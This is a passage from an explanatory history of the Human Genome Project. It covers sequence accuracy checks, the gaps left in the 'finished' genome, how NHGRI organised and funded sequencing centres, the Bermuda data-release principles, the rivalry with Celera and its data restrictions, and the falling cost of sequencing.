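These samples were small, and the checkers belonged to the same project. NHGRI later commissioned a much larger study from a team at Stanford. Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues, in *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence* (2004), examined 34 Mb in 197 clones from seven centres. They broke up each clone again, sequenced the pieces, and combined the new reads with the centre's own data to produce what they considered the best possible sequence. They then compared it with the one the centre had submitted.

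All seven centres met the standard. The average was about one wrong base in 54,000, ranging from one in 154,000 at the best centre to one in 25,000 at the worst. The team found no errors in 59 of the clones. In 12 clones it found larger mistakes, each affecting at least 50 bases in a row. Most of these came from repetitive passages, where a centre had joined the wrong ends or used a copy that had lost some of its DNA.

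After adjusting for how much of the genome each centre had produced, Schmutz and colleagues expected about nine wrong bases per million and one larger mistake every 6 Mb. At those rates, the finished genome would contain some 26,000 wrong bases and nearly 500 larger mistakes. That accuracy is still about ten times better than the project required.

The evidence that the sequence met its standard is strong, but the tenfold margin is less certain. The team had sampled clones from 2001 and 2002, and thought that clones from earlier and later in the project probably contained more errors. The seven centres had produced 55 percent of the human sequence. Another 39 percent came from the Sanger Institute in Britain and from DOE's Joint Genome Institute working with Stanford, the team's own institution. Those two groups had only exchanged computer files, a weaker test that misses some errors. The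 study did not examine the remaining 6 percent, which came from many small contributors.

The consortium's final paper, *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004), also gives an error rate of about one in 100,000, or 99.999 percent accuracy. Guyer and colleagues give the accuracy as 99.99 percent, which was the target.

### What "finished" left out

The standards that the project's scientists agreed in 1997 also required finished sequence to have no gaps. This was harder to achieve than accuracy, and everyone knew that parts of the genome would fall short. The centres could sequence only DNA that they could copy in bacteria or yeast, and some highly repetitive regions would not copy reliably. These included the centromeres, the pinched sections of chromosomes that help a cell distribute them when it divides.

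A note in the 1998 plan defined the finished genome as the portion of human DNA that current technology could stably clone and sequence. The centromeres and similar regions might therefore be missing in 2003. If a sequencing centre could not close a gap elsewhere, it had to record the gap's position and size.

Someone then had to decide when a centre had tried hard enough. Eight scientists from the sequencing centres each took responsibility for certain chromosomes and reported on the gaps that remained. With the project's managers, they could examine each of about 27,000 joins between neighbouring clones and ask for the evidence that it was correct. NHGRI's staff also received weekly counts of the finished bases each centre had deposited. They could have given a slow centre's work to another centre, but never had to.

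The agencies declared the sequence complete in April 2003. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*, the target by then was to finish 95 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome, and the centres finished 99 percent.

The consortium's 2004 paper describes 2.85 Gb of sequence with 341 gaps. *Finishing the finished human chromosome 22 sequence* (Cole, McCann and colleagues, 2008) divides these into 308 gaps in the gene-containing part of the genome, covering about 28 Mb, and 33 in the repetitive regions, mainly at the centromeres and the ends of chromosomes. The 33 were much larger and accounted for most of the missing DNA. Cole and colleagues went back to chromosome 22, the first that the project had published as finished, and closed 8 of its 11 gaps with a combination of methods, adding about 1 Mb of new sequence.

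The planners published the exclusion in 1998, almost five years before they claimed success, and described which regions they expected to leave out. That weakens the criticism that the project changed its standard to fit its results. They also kept the parts of the standard that a centre could fail, such as the error rate and the duty to record each gap. Still, a standard that excuses whatever current methods can't do is hard to fail, and calling 92 percent of the genome "complete" was generous. But without some exclusion of this kind, the project would have had no way to end. Its managers would have gone on paying for the last few percent until somebody invented a better method, which took almost twenty years.

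The better method was to read much longer pieces. By the late 2010s some machines could read more than 100,000 bases at a time, enough to span many of the repeats that 500-base reads could not. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published a human genome without gaps, sequenced with such machines. The cells it had used contained no Y chromosome, so it published the Y in 2023.

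## How did the money turn laboratories into sequencing centres?

NIH's usual grant pays one scientist to pursue a question for several years and leaves them free to change direction. Sequencing a genome requires many people to produce parts that fit together, on time and to the same standard. During the 1990s NHGRI therefore moved from loosely supervised grants to awards that let its staff enforce yearly goals and shift money between laboratories. In 1996 it divided $23.3 million among eight sequencing groups. In 2002 it spent $199.3 million, and about 85 percent went to three centres.

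### From mapping grants to centres

NHGRI's staff first proposed to fund mapping through large centre grants. As Guyer and colleagues recall in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, several members of the advisory council objected. These members thought some NIH centres in other fields had kept their funding long after ceasing to be useful, and they doubted that staff could end a large award if a centre failed to deliver. NHGRI used program-project grants instead.

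A program project combines several related studies under one award, but each study has its own leader, who can take it in a new direction. If one leader on a chromosome-mapping project stops putting DNA fragments in order and studies an interesting gene instead, the shared map has a gap.

The council then accepted centre grants, provided that staff watched them closely and renewed them only where there was a clear continuing need. Staff asked for more frequent reports, telephoned regularly and visited every year. NHGRI paid for 18 of these centres, called Genome Science and Technology Centers. They worked on maps of eleven human chromosomes, three new sequencing technologies, and the genomes of the worm, the fruit fly and yeast.

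Lambright's (2002) study of how the project was run, *Managing “Big Science”*, lists six founding centres. Three of them, the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, Washington University in St. Louis and Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, later received most of the sequencing money. Lambright adds that spreading the work around the country helped the project politically because it gave more congressional districts a stake in it.

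NHGRI also set the normal length of a genome grant at three years, while most NIH institutes gave five-year grants. It mostly invited applications for particular tasks instead of waiting for scientists to propose their own ideas. Both practices let it move money sooner when a method failed or a better one appeared.

### The pilot projects

Robert Waterston of Washington University and John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England were already sequencing the worm *C. elegans* together when, in 1994, they asked NIH to start sequencing human DNA on a large scale. NIH had not expected to pay for such work for at least another two years. According to Lambright, Waterston and Sulston were willing to accept 99.9 percent accuracy instead of 99.99 percent. At that rate, errors would have been about as common as the real differences between two people's DNA. The experts NIH consulted supported the proposal,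 but the agency decided to test several methods first.

The call for applications, NHGRI's *Pilot Projects for Sequencing of the Human Genome* (1995), required each group to sequence at least 1 Mb of continuous DNA in three years. Applicants also had to explain how their method and laboratory management would scale up to the whole genome. The project's physical map was to have a marker every 100 kb, which was too coarse to sequence from, so each group had to show, on at least 5 Mb, how it would use such a map to prepare DNA for sequencing.

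Six groups with quite different ideas won awards, according to NHGRI's *Pilot Study Explores Feasibility of Sequencing Human DNA* (1996). Washington University received $6.7 million for the first year, partly to test ways of managing a large operation. The Whitehead Institute received $4.1 million to build a robotic system that about 25 people could run. Stanford received $2.5 million and planned to do more mapping at the start to make computer assembly easier. The University of Washington in Seattle received $1 million and planned to use a detailed map to reduce the number of sequencing reactions.

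These were still ordinary grants, but NHGRI's staff supervised them more closely as the pilots went on. They asked each centre to submit a management plan for their approval, and set up an advisory committee that visited the centres and reviewed their production figures. Guyer and colleagues write that the committee's backing was especially useful when a scientist was reluctant to do what staff asked.

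By the third year, the groups differed widely in scale and cost per base. NHGRI's *Human Genome Sequencing Projects Receive Third Year of Funding* (1998) lists seven groups that shared $60.5 million and aimed to sequence about 117 Mb in total. Washington University took on about half of that for $26.8 million, or $0.45 a base. The same calculation gives $0.44 for Baylor, $0.63 for the Whitehead and just over $1 for the University of Washington. These figures are only roughly comparable because the groups also used the money to develop new methods.

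### Cooperative agreements

In January 1998 NHGRI invited applications for full-scale sequencing under a different kind of award, the cooperative agreement. Agency staff help manage the work under such an agreement, and they can raise or cut the funding before the award ends. NHGRI wanted more control than a grant allows, since a grant leaves the work to the scientist. A contract would have required it to specify the product years ahead, and the technology was changing too quickly for that. NHGRI needed permission from the NIH director's office each time it used a cooperative agreement.

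Under the terms in NHGRI's *Research Network for Large-Scale Sequencing of the Human Genome* (1998), each centre agreed to yearly milestones, a quality standard and a cost. The centres' directors sat on a steering committee with three outside scientists and NHGRI's representatives, who together had one vote. NHGRI's staff could not direct the work, but they could recommend cutting a centre's funding if it missed its goals, held back data or fell behind the state of the art. The institute also compared the large centres' progress, so a centre could meet all its commitments and still lose money to a faster one.

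The call was for three to five large production centres and up to four smaller projects, which might test a new technology or close difficult gaps. Only scientists who had directed projects that had finished 7.5 Mb of sequence could run a production centre. In September 1998 NHGRI offered an earlier review to groups that would have 15 Mb finished by December, and reserved about half the money for them. These rules were a sensible way to find laboratories that could deliver, but they favoured those that had already grown large with pilot money. A newcomer with a better method could get only a smaller award.

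NHGRI published the original call four months before Celera announced its plans, so the company's challenge cannot explain the decision to concentrate the work. It may help explain why NHGRI's expected first-year spending rose from about $70 million in January to up to $120 million by September.

### Three centres or seven?

In March 1999 NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to the Whitehead Institute, Washington University and Baylor, according to its *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*. Seachrist, in BioWorld, gives their shares as $35 million, $33.2 million and $13.4 million respectively.

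Guyer and colleagues write that NHGRI chose three centres, but the institute's budget table in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* lists seven for 1999. The three awards in March were for large-scale production, and NHGRI said then that it would make more after a second review. Seachrist expected three or four more laboratories to join that summer. That fits the table, which lists four smaller groups that received between $3.9 million and $7.2 million each.

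The table does not name the centres, but its three largest entries closely match the sums announced for the Whitehead, Washington University and Baylor in 1996 and 1998. The figures below, in millions of dollars, assume that the entries belong to those three centres.

| Year | Groups paid | Total | Whitehead, Washington University and Baylor | All other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 8 | 23.3 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
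| 1998 | 10 | 71.1 | 46.0 | 25.1 |
| 1999 | 7 | 130.0 | 108.5 | 21.5 |
| 2000 | 12 | 150.2 | 130.7 | 19.5 |
| 2002 | 10 | 199.3 | 168.4 | 25.2 |

(The entries for 2002 add up to $193.6 million, slightly less than the published total.)

The smaller groups together received about $25 million in both 1998 and 2002, while almost all of the growth in funding went to the three large centres. The Whitehead's funding grew fastest, from $8.8 million in 1998 to $45.2 million in 1999, even though it had produced fewer bases per dollar in its pilot than Washington University or Baylor. Besides price, reviewers considered whether a centre could increase its output and adopt new technology, and the Whitehead had built its pilot around automation.

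Some groups lost their funding. Three of the eight in the table for 1996 no longer appear after 1998. Judging by the sums, they were Stanford, the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center and The Institute for Genomic Research, whose founder had left to run Celera. An allocation that appears to be the University of Washington's fell from $8.9 million in 1998 to $2.6 million in 2000 and then partly recovered.

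The harm to these groups is hard to measure. A laboratory that loses a large award may also lose trained staff and any method it has not finished developing. But it could sometimes stay in the project, as Stanford did by sequencing with DOE's Joint Genome Institute. Lambright reports that some of the excluded collaborators were angry, and that most came round after private meetings with Francis Collins, NHGRI's director. The biologist Sydney Brenner did not come round, and compared the managed project to "Stalinist Russia".

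The advisory council's original worry about centres also proved reasonable. The same three centres were still receiving NHGRI's sequencing money in 2020. They may have kept winning on merit or become too important to drop.

NHGRI also sped up spending without a larger budget. It gradually moved the centres' renewal dates earlier until they coincided, and gave each centre a full year's money for a shorter period. For example, a centre that received $12 million for ten months instead of twelve could spend $1.2 million a month instead of $1 million. The common date also let reviewers compare all the large centres at once.

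### Work inside a centre

In an ordinary biology laboratory, one student or postdoctoral researcher might prepare the DNA, run the reactions, read the sequence and interpret it. This is good training, but it is slow, and two people seldom do a step exactly the same way. The sequencing centres split the process into separate jobs and automated what they could. Robots prepared DNA samples, and software tracked them from step to step.

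Doctoral students had done much of the early work and found it tedious, so the centres hired scores of technicians. Waterston's laboratory at Washington University came to employ 200 people, who worked in shifts to run it 19 hours a day. In 1988, the National Research Council had imagined centres of 30 to 100 people.

Richard Myers, who led the Stanford group, recalled visiting a Motorola mobile phone factory in Illinois with others from the genome programme to see how an assembly line worked (quoted in Schloss, *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*). The process had 30 or 40 steps, each with its own quality check, and workers stopped the line if a check failed.

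Small failure rates compound quickly in a process that long. About 74 percent of samples come through 30 steps intact if each step works 99 percent of the time, but only 21 percent do if each works 95 percent of the time. Checking every step shows which one is failing and saves the cost of processing samples that are already ruined.

Myers also found it hard to improve a production line while it was running, because any change interrupted the output. Most groups therefore set up a development team that was almost separate from production. The team still had to stay close to the production staff, who knew which step was the bottleneck, because developers working alone might solve a problem that production did not have. NHGRI let the large centres spend up to 10 percent of their budgets on development but required them to include that spending in their reported cost per base. This gave centres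 a reason to choose improvements that would soon pay for themselves.

### Recruiting from outside biology

Building these production lines required skills that few biologists had. In 1988 NIH began inviting genome applications from computer scientists, materials scientists, physicists, mathematicians and engineers, most of whom had received little NIH money before.

The invitation would have achieved little if the usual panels had reviewed the applications. NIH panels usually judged whether a scientist had a good hypothesis and a good way to test it, and an engineer with a faster way to separate DNA fragments would have had no hypothesis to offer. Cheryl Corsaro, who ran the early genome reviews, told Schloss that officials feared the panels would dismiss mapping as data gathering. Some people also thought a laboratory could develop technology "on a back burner" and did not need a whole grant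 for it.

NIH used special review panels from March 1988 and set up a permanent one, the Genome Study Section, which began work in 1990. Elke Jordan, NHGRI's deputy director, recalled that staff still had to train the reviewers to look at applications differently. NHGRI also wrote its priorities into the calls for proposals, so that reviewers had to consider how much a technology would help the project.

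Some of the grants suited people who were new to the subject. NHGRI's *Low-Cost, High-Accuracy DNA Sequencing Technologies* (1997) offered exploratory grants of up to $100,000 a year and did not require preliminary results, which a physicist who had never worked with DNA was unlikely to have. It did call for a timetable with measurable milestones, because the institute's staff had found that technology projects moved faster with one.

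Between 1992 and 1995, NHGRI also made nine awards for people with doctorates in other sciences to train in biology. Four of the recipients came from physics, mathematics or engineering, and Schloss reports that all four went on to successful careers in genomic technology. With so few awards, the programme probably did less to change who worked in genomics than the centres' own hiring of engineers and programmers.

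### Coordination without a central authority

Nobody was in charge of all twenty sequencing centres, and each funder followed its own rules. Collins had authority only over NHGRI's part of the project, though the press often treated him as the head of all of it.

Scientists had tried to coordinate the work through an international association, the Human Genome Organisation. It ran useful workshops on single chromosomes, but it had no secure income and no power over funders. Coordination worked better when the funders dealt with each other directly, especially NHGRI and the Wellcome Trust.

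During the pilots, laboratories claimed regions of the genome and discouraged others from working there. Claims prevented duplication, but a slow laboratory could hold up a whole region. A shortage of mapped DNA made the problem worse, because mapping had fallen behind sequencing. NHGRI's staff eventually wrote rules for claiming a region and for giving it up if the holder was delaying the project.

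In *Contemplating the End of the Beginning*, Collins (2001) describes a February 1999 meeting in Houston as a major turning point. The centres had sequenced less than 15 percent of the genome, and Collins wanted to bring the working draft forward by about 18 months, to the spring of 2000.

He had estimated that the five largest centres could together produce up to 36 million reads a year once they had expanded. These were the three large NHGRI centres, the Sanger Centre and DOE's Joint Genome Institute. At 500 bases a read, with three-quarters of the reads succeeding, the yearly output would be:

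36,000,000 × 500 × 0.75 = 13.5 billion bases

Since the genome has about 3 billion bases, the centres would read each one 4.5 times on average. Collins thought a draft needed four to five reads per base.

The five directors argued for most of the day before they all agreed. Some centres would have to increase their output tenfold within months, and in the directors' experience, attempts to grow more than two- or threefold in a year almost always failed. The centres would also have to stop choosing their own DNA clones region by region and rely on a central system. That put heavy pressure on Washington University, which was still building the map of clones for the whole genome.

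After that, the five held a conference call every Friday at 11 a.m. and reviewed one another's output and quality each month. Lambright notes that they had to show one another their work almost as they did it, and that Collins reprimanded some directors who resisted. The wider group of sixteen centres met in May and September 1999 and assigned each centre its own regions, replacing the earlier system of claims. Nearly every centre met its goals.

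The plan still nearly slipped. The new sequencing machines worked badly in their first months, and by September the centres were well behind their May projections. But by January 2000 the centres were sequencing 1,000 bases a second, 24 hours a day. At that speed, the 13.5 billion bases in Collins's estimate would take about five months.

The directors had strong reasons to cooperate even without the weekly calls. They shared a rival in Celera, and none of them could complete the genome alone. The arrangement was also easier to run because five centres were doing 80 to 85 percent of the work.

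### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust gathered about 40 leaders of genome research in Bermuda. They agreed that every laboratory would put its sequence into public databases within 24 hours of assembling a stretch longer than 1 or 2 kb. Until then, the American guideline had allowed laboratories six months after verifying their data. In most of biology, scientists kept their data private until they published a paper.

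The idea came from the worm project. Worm researchers traditionally shared results before publication, and Sulston and Waterston were already releasing their worm sequence this way. They led the discussion in Bermuda, and the other centre directors adopted the policy unanimously. Further meetings in 1997 and 1998 refined the principles, according to *Bermuda 2.0*, a commentary written twenty years later.

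The agreement had no legal force, and it never became the formal international treaty that some people later wanted. The funders enforced it through their awards. NHGRI made release a condition of its cooperative agreements, and a centre got no credit for sequence it had not deposited.

Quick release under the Bermuda Principles helped the centres avoid duplication, since each could see what the others had already covered. It also made raw sequence harder to patent, because an invention has to be new and published sequence is not. NHGRI opposed patents on human sequence without further biological information about it. But American law generally lets universities own what they invent with federal grants, so instead of banning such patents, the institute discouraged them and monitored its grantees. Scientists could still apply for a patent if their experiments had shown a use for the sequence,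 so the principles did not end gene patents.

The policy also won support for the project, because researchers anywhere could use the data at once. In March 2000, President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, publicly praised the project's scientists for releasing their data and urged others to do the same.

In exchange for this support, the centres gave up the usual head start in analysing their own data. Celera also got each day's sequence from them but did not release its own.

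## What did companies contribute, and what did the contest with Celera change?

The sequencing centres bought their machines from companies, mainly Applied Biosystems and Amersham. In 1998 Perkin-Elmer, which owned Applied Biosystems, set up Celera, so the same corporation was both supplying the public project and competing with it.

### Better sequencing machines

Leroy Hood's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology led the effort to automate Sanger's method in the 1980s, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the project. Applied Biosystems turned the idea into a product. A technician labelled the copies ending in each of the four bases with a different coloured dye, so all four batches could run down a single lane of gel while a laser read the colours. But technicians still had to pour and load every gel by hand.

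The sequencing machines of the late 1990s replaced the slab of gel with capillaries, glass tubes about as fine as a hair. These machines could refill the tubes and load the samples automatically, and samples could no longer drift into the next lane. Collins and colleagues write that NHGRI and DOE grants contributed significantly to this use of capillaries. NHGRI also paid for early research on DNA microarrays, chips that test a sample for thousands of sequences at once. This research laid the groundwork for the company Affymetrix.

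The project also gave the makers of sequencing machines reliable customers. The five centres that did most of the sequencing had to meet output targets and keep their costs down, so they had to keep their equipment up to date. If one machine produces 600 reads a day, the 36 million reads a year in Collins's 1999 plan would keep about 165 machines running all year, and a manufacturer could reach nearly all the buyers by selling to those five centres.

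These buyers were also well placed to find faults like those that slowed the centres' new capillary machines in 1999, because a centre running dozens of machines day and night would probably find a fault much sooner than a laboratory with one.

Galas and colleagues, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, think the sequence would have taken many more years without Applied Biosystems' capillary machines. That may give the machines too much credit, because the large centres were already sequencing at $0.50 a base by October 1998, before they had many of them. Collins and colleagues also credit better enzymes and dyes, automated sample preparation, and laboratory software.

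### Gene fragments and the Merck database

Companies were collecting human sequence well before Celera. In 1991 Craig Venter, then a scientist at NIH, announced a quick way to find genes. A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and a laboratory can copy that RNA back into DNA and read a few hundred bases of it. That short sequence identifies a gene without showing what the gene does.

NIH applied for patents on Venter's fragments despite furious objections from James Watson, who soon resigned. The patent office rejected the first applications in 1992, and NIH abandoned the effort in 1994. By then Venter had left to run a non-profit institute, and the company Human Genome Sciences held patent rights to some of its results. That company and a competitor, Incyte, were applying for broad patents on genes that nobody yet understood.

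The drug company Merck feared that its researchers would need permission from many patent holders to work on several genes at once. In 1994 it announced it would pay for a public collection of gene fragments. Robert Waterston's laboratory at Washington University sequenced the fragments and put the results in a public database within 48 hours, and Merck got no special access. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences. Merck could afford to give the data away because it made its money from drugs, whereas Incyte was trying to make money from the genes.

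### Celera's plan

When Venter launched Celera in May 1998, he said it would sequence the whole genome within three years and sell access to the results. It would release data every three months, not every night as the public project did. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* records his reply to public scientists who objected. He said that a company did not have to release anything, and that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never".

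Most users ended up waiting much longer than three months. As far as the economist Williams (2010) could establish in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Celera first released the vast majority of its data with its draft in February 2001, though a few early subscribers saw some of it sooner. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for the database, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Celera also planned to do its own research and to patent genes.

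### Sequencing without a map

The public centres assembled the genome one mapped clone at a time. *Minimus*, a paper on assembly software, reports 2,000 to 3,000 reads for each clone of 50 to 150 kb, which a computer can easily fit together. But making and ordering enough clones to cover the genome took an enormous amount of laboratory work.

Celera skipped the map and used *whole-genome shotgun sequencing*, in which a laboratory breaks up the entire genome at random, reads the pieces, and has a computer assemble all of them at once. Venter's institute had sequenced a bacterium this way in 1995, but the human genome is full of repeated sequences and more than 1,600 times as long.

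Suppose part of a chromosome runs A–R–B–R–C–R–D, where R is the same 6,000-base repeat each time and the other letters are stretches that occur only once. A 500-base read can cover the border between A and R, or between R and B, but it is too short to link A to B across R. The order A–R–C–R–B–R–D would produce the same reads, so the computer can't determine whether B or C comes first. It might also merge the reads from all three copies of R into one copy, join A to D through it, and leave B and C out of the assembled sequence.

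The map-first method avoids this if the copies of R are far enough apart that each clone contains only one. The centre assembles A–R–B, B–R–C and C–R–D separately, then joins them where they overlap.

Celera addressed this by reading both ends of longer fragments of known length. If one end of a 10,000-base fragment is in A and the other is in B, then B must come after A, even though neither read crosses the repeat. The method fails when a repeat is longer than the fragments.

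Maps did not solve the problem completely either. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues, 2024) describes places where even the current version of the public sequence merges two nearly identical stretches into one. Small differences between the two stretches then look like differences between a person's maternal and paternal DNA.

Celera tested its method on smaller genomes, including the fruit fly's, but *Life Will Never Be the Same* (Strivens, 2000) reported "significant debate" among biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor meeting in May 2000 about whether the method would suit larger ones. By then the public project had 85 percent of the human genome in draft.

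### The public response and the truce

Celera's announcement caught the public project off guard, according to *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*. After their summer trial persuaded the centres to produce a draft first, NHGRI had to revise its call for applications. Its advisory council then spent eight hours over two days discussing how to organise and fund the expansion, longer than it has spent on any such plan before or since.

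DOE considered working with Celera instead. In 1998 Aristides Patrinos, who managed its genome programme, and others explored a joint sequencing project with Venter, but the plan collapsed when the Wellcome Trust's leaders found out.

Later attempts to combine the two efforts also failed. Patrinos, Collins and Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust blamed the dispute over access to data, not the difference in method. Celera wanted the terms of access to depend on where a scientist worked, and the public project's leaders thought any such restriction would delay research.

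Outside observers worried that the quarrel was damaging everyone's credibility. Patrinos helped negotiate a truce. The two sides agreed to announce their drafts together, which they did in June 2000, and they later published them at the same time. President Clinton announced the drafts at the White House, and Tony Blair made a companion announcement in London. Celera went on charging for access to its database after the truce.

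### Did Celera depend on public data?

Celera combined its own reads with data from the public project, according to *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism*, a review for medical researchers. Celera and the public project disagreed about how much the public data had helped.

In 2002 Waterston, Eric Lander of the Whitehead Institute and John Sulston of the Sanger Centre argued that the public sequence had helped Celera a great deal. Celera had cut that sequence into artificial reads, but these overlapped so regularly that a computer could easily put them back together. In their view, Celera had partly rebuilt the public assembly and had not shown that its own method worked on a human genome. Gene Myers, who led the work on Celera's assembly software, and his colleagues replied that cutting up the sequence had removed the information about where each piece belonged, and that the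 long-range order came from Celera's own paired reads.

Better evidence came in 2004, when Istrail and colleagues published an assembly that Celera had made in 2001 from its own reads alone. About 97 percent of it matched the nearly finished public sequence in order and direction, though the public draft had covered nearly identical repeats better. Researchers needed the public sequence to check this assembly, but Celera could probably have produced a useful draft by itself. The genome it published in 2001 did not prove that.

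### Did the contest bring the sequence sooner?

Galas, who had once run DOE's part of the project, and his colleagues argue that Celera spurred on the public centres, and that the two efforts produced a first genome sooner, and with more data, than either would have alone. The dates fit this account, since within five months of Celera's launch the public project added a draft to its plan and brought its finish date forward.

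But some of this acceleration would have happened anyway. Sulston, Waterston and Lander had been calling for a much faster project since the mid-1990s, and NHGRI had already invited applications for full-scale sequencing. The public centres would also have wanted capillary machines without competition from Celera.

The case for Celera's influence is stronger for the draft than for the finished sequence. The public centres adopted the draft as a goal largely because of Celera, and put most of their effort into it. When they announced the draft, they had finished only about 20 percent of the genome. The capacity they had built for the draft later helped them finish the rest quickly, but without a race they could have spent 1999 and 2000 finishing more of the genome as they went. Celera stopped sequencing the human genome after its 2001 paper and left the finishing to the public project.

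### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera's 2001 draft included some genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at them on Celera's website or on a free DVD, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. But users could not pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. These terms mattered for each gene only until the public project sequenced it, and by 2003 it had sequenced them all.

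Williams used this arrangement to measure what happens when a company restricts basic data. She identified 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 and compared them with 2,851 that the public project sequenced that year. For each gene, she counted later papers on its links to diseases and other traits and checked whether anyone offered a diagnostic test based on it.

The raw comparison is unfair to Celera. The public project chose to sequence some medically important genes early, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were on average less promising. Williams therefore adjusted for how many papers scientists had published about each gene before 2001 and, in a second version, also for the gene's position in the genome. The last column below shows the shortfall in both versions, as a share of the average for all genes.

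| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Shortfall after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 12 to 15% |
| At least tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% | 28 to 35% |
| Well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17 to 21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22 to 23% |

Williams sums up the loss as 20 to 30 percent, which is fair for these results as a group but too high for papers. She also calculates from the unadjusted gap that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests if they had matched the other genes. The adjusted estimates imply roughly 440 to 550 more papers and slightly more than 20 more tests.

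Two further checks make it harder to attribute the gap to the choice of genes. Williams followed individual genes over time and found that researchers published more papers on them once they became public. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. Earlier papers on a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The yearly rate of research on the later group soon matched that of the earlier group, but knowledge of what the later genes did stayed behind by about as much as one lost year would explain. That difference was statistically significant in only some years.

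Celera's restrictions did lasting harm even though they were short-lived and Celera had every reason to sell licences. A company that asked for a licence had to reveal its idea to Celera, which was developing products of its own. If the company waited until it had invested in a test, Celera could demand a larger share of the profits. Academics were also unsure of the rules. One scientist told Williams she did not know whether she was allowed to share the data with her own graduate students.

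The study doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company sped up the public project, research on every gene started earlier, and that gain could outweigh the loss on 6 percent of them. Some scientists may also have worked on other genes instead, which would make the total loss smaller.

### Why gene patents had less effect

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, reached a different result for patents. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later research and commercial investment, and found that gene patents had no important effect on either, on average. They had to correct for a bias in the opposite direction, because patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before they were patented.

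The two results are compatible because the restrictions worked differently. An inventor who gets a patent has to publish the sequence, so other scientists can build on it, and patent holders rarely pursued academic researchers. Celera's users had to accept a contract before they could see the data. The studies also used different comparison groups. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes that were free from the start, while Sampat and Williams compared genes in granted patent applications with genes in rejected ones. If a pending application deters researchers whether or not it succeeds, the second comparison will miss some of the harm.

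### What companies could own

Many of the scientists who met in Bermuda in 1996 opposed patents on raw sequence but welcomed patents on drugs or tests developed from it. One argued that the sequence should be public because this would encourage others to make patentable inventions.

Germany's research ministry tried to give the country's companies a head start by letting a group of drug and chemical firms see new sequence three months before the public. One reason was that inventors in Europe, unlike those in the United States, did not have a year after publication to file for a patent. Collins and Patrinos warned the ministry in 1997 that it was putting itself outside the international project, and by 1998 it had dropped the rule for its sequencing laboratories. The ministry later said it could not trace a single patent to the arrangement.

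The German firms may have gained little from three months with raw sequence, but Celera's customers valued a longer lead. They paid millions of dollars for data they knew would be free within two years because, Venter said, "They didn't want to wait for it."

The public was better served by keeping the sequence free and letting companies profit from what they sold to the centres or made from the data. Applied Biosystems could sell machines and Merck could sell drugs without controlling the genome. Celera's database was different because the restrictions that made it worth buying also made the genes harder for others to study.

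Williams suggests that a public body could have bought out Celera's rights and released the genes immediately. That would have rewarded the company for sequencing them without delaying anyone else's research. But the buyer would have had to agree on a price for data that the public project was going to produce anyway.

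## Why did sequencing keep getting cheaper after the project ended?

In 2003 the project's sequencing centres could have produced a second human genome for around $50 million. By 2022 NHGRI-funded centres could sequence a human genome for about $500. Most of the fall in cost came from machines that went on sale after the project ended. These machines worked well on human DNA largely because the project had produced a reference sequence to compare it with.

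### The cost curve

NHGRI has collected detailed costs from its centres since 2001, and its published series runs to May 2022. It compares the cost of a genome with Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to double every two years. The last column of the table shows what a genome would have cost if its price had halved every two years.

| Date | Cost per Mb of raw sequence | Cost per genome | Cost per genome under Moore's law |
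|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292 | $95.3 million | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $397 | $7.1 million | $11.9 million |
| April 2008 | $15 | $1.35 million | $10.0 million |
| July 2011 | $0.12 | $10,497 | $3.2 million |
| April 2015 | $0.05 | $4,211 | $885,000 |
| July 2015 | $0.015 | $1,363 | $812,000 |
| May 2022 | $0.006 | $525 | $78,000 |

(The genome costs follow the copy of the series in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* reprints them too, but its rows slip out of place after 2015 and no longer match its own prices per Mb.)

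Between 2001 and October 2007, while the centres were still using Sanger's method, the cost of sequencing a genome fell 13-fold. In the next four years it fell more than 900-fold. Since then it has fallen about 15-fold, which is slower than Moore's law.

The figure covers labour, chemicals, overheads, the price of the machines spread over three years, and the cost of depositing the data. It leaves out quality checks, project management, developing new methods, and nearly all the analysis, including finding where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence and what the differences mean. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that the series is not adjusted for inflation.

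It is also an estimate, not the bill for an actual genome. Human DNA made up most of the centres' output only from 2009. NHGRI takes the average cost of a megabase from all their work and multiplies it by the size of the genome and by coverage, the number of times a laboratory has to read each base on average:

cost per genome = cost per Mb × 3,000 × coverage

NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage for Sanger reads and, from April 2008, 30-fold coverage for the much shorter reads of the new machines. For a genome of 3,000 megabases, the cost was therefore $397.09 × 3,000 × 6, or $7.1 million, in October 2007 and $15.03 × 3,000 × 30, or $1.35 million, in April 2008. The cost per base fell 26-fold in those six months, but the cost per genome fell only about fivefold because the shorter reads required five times the coverage.

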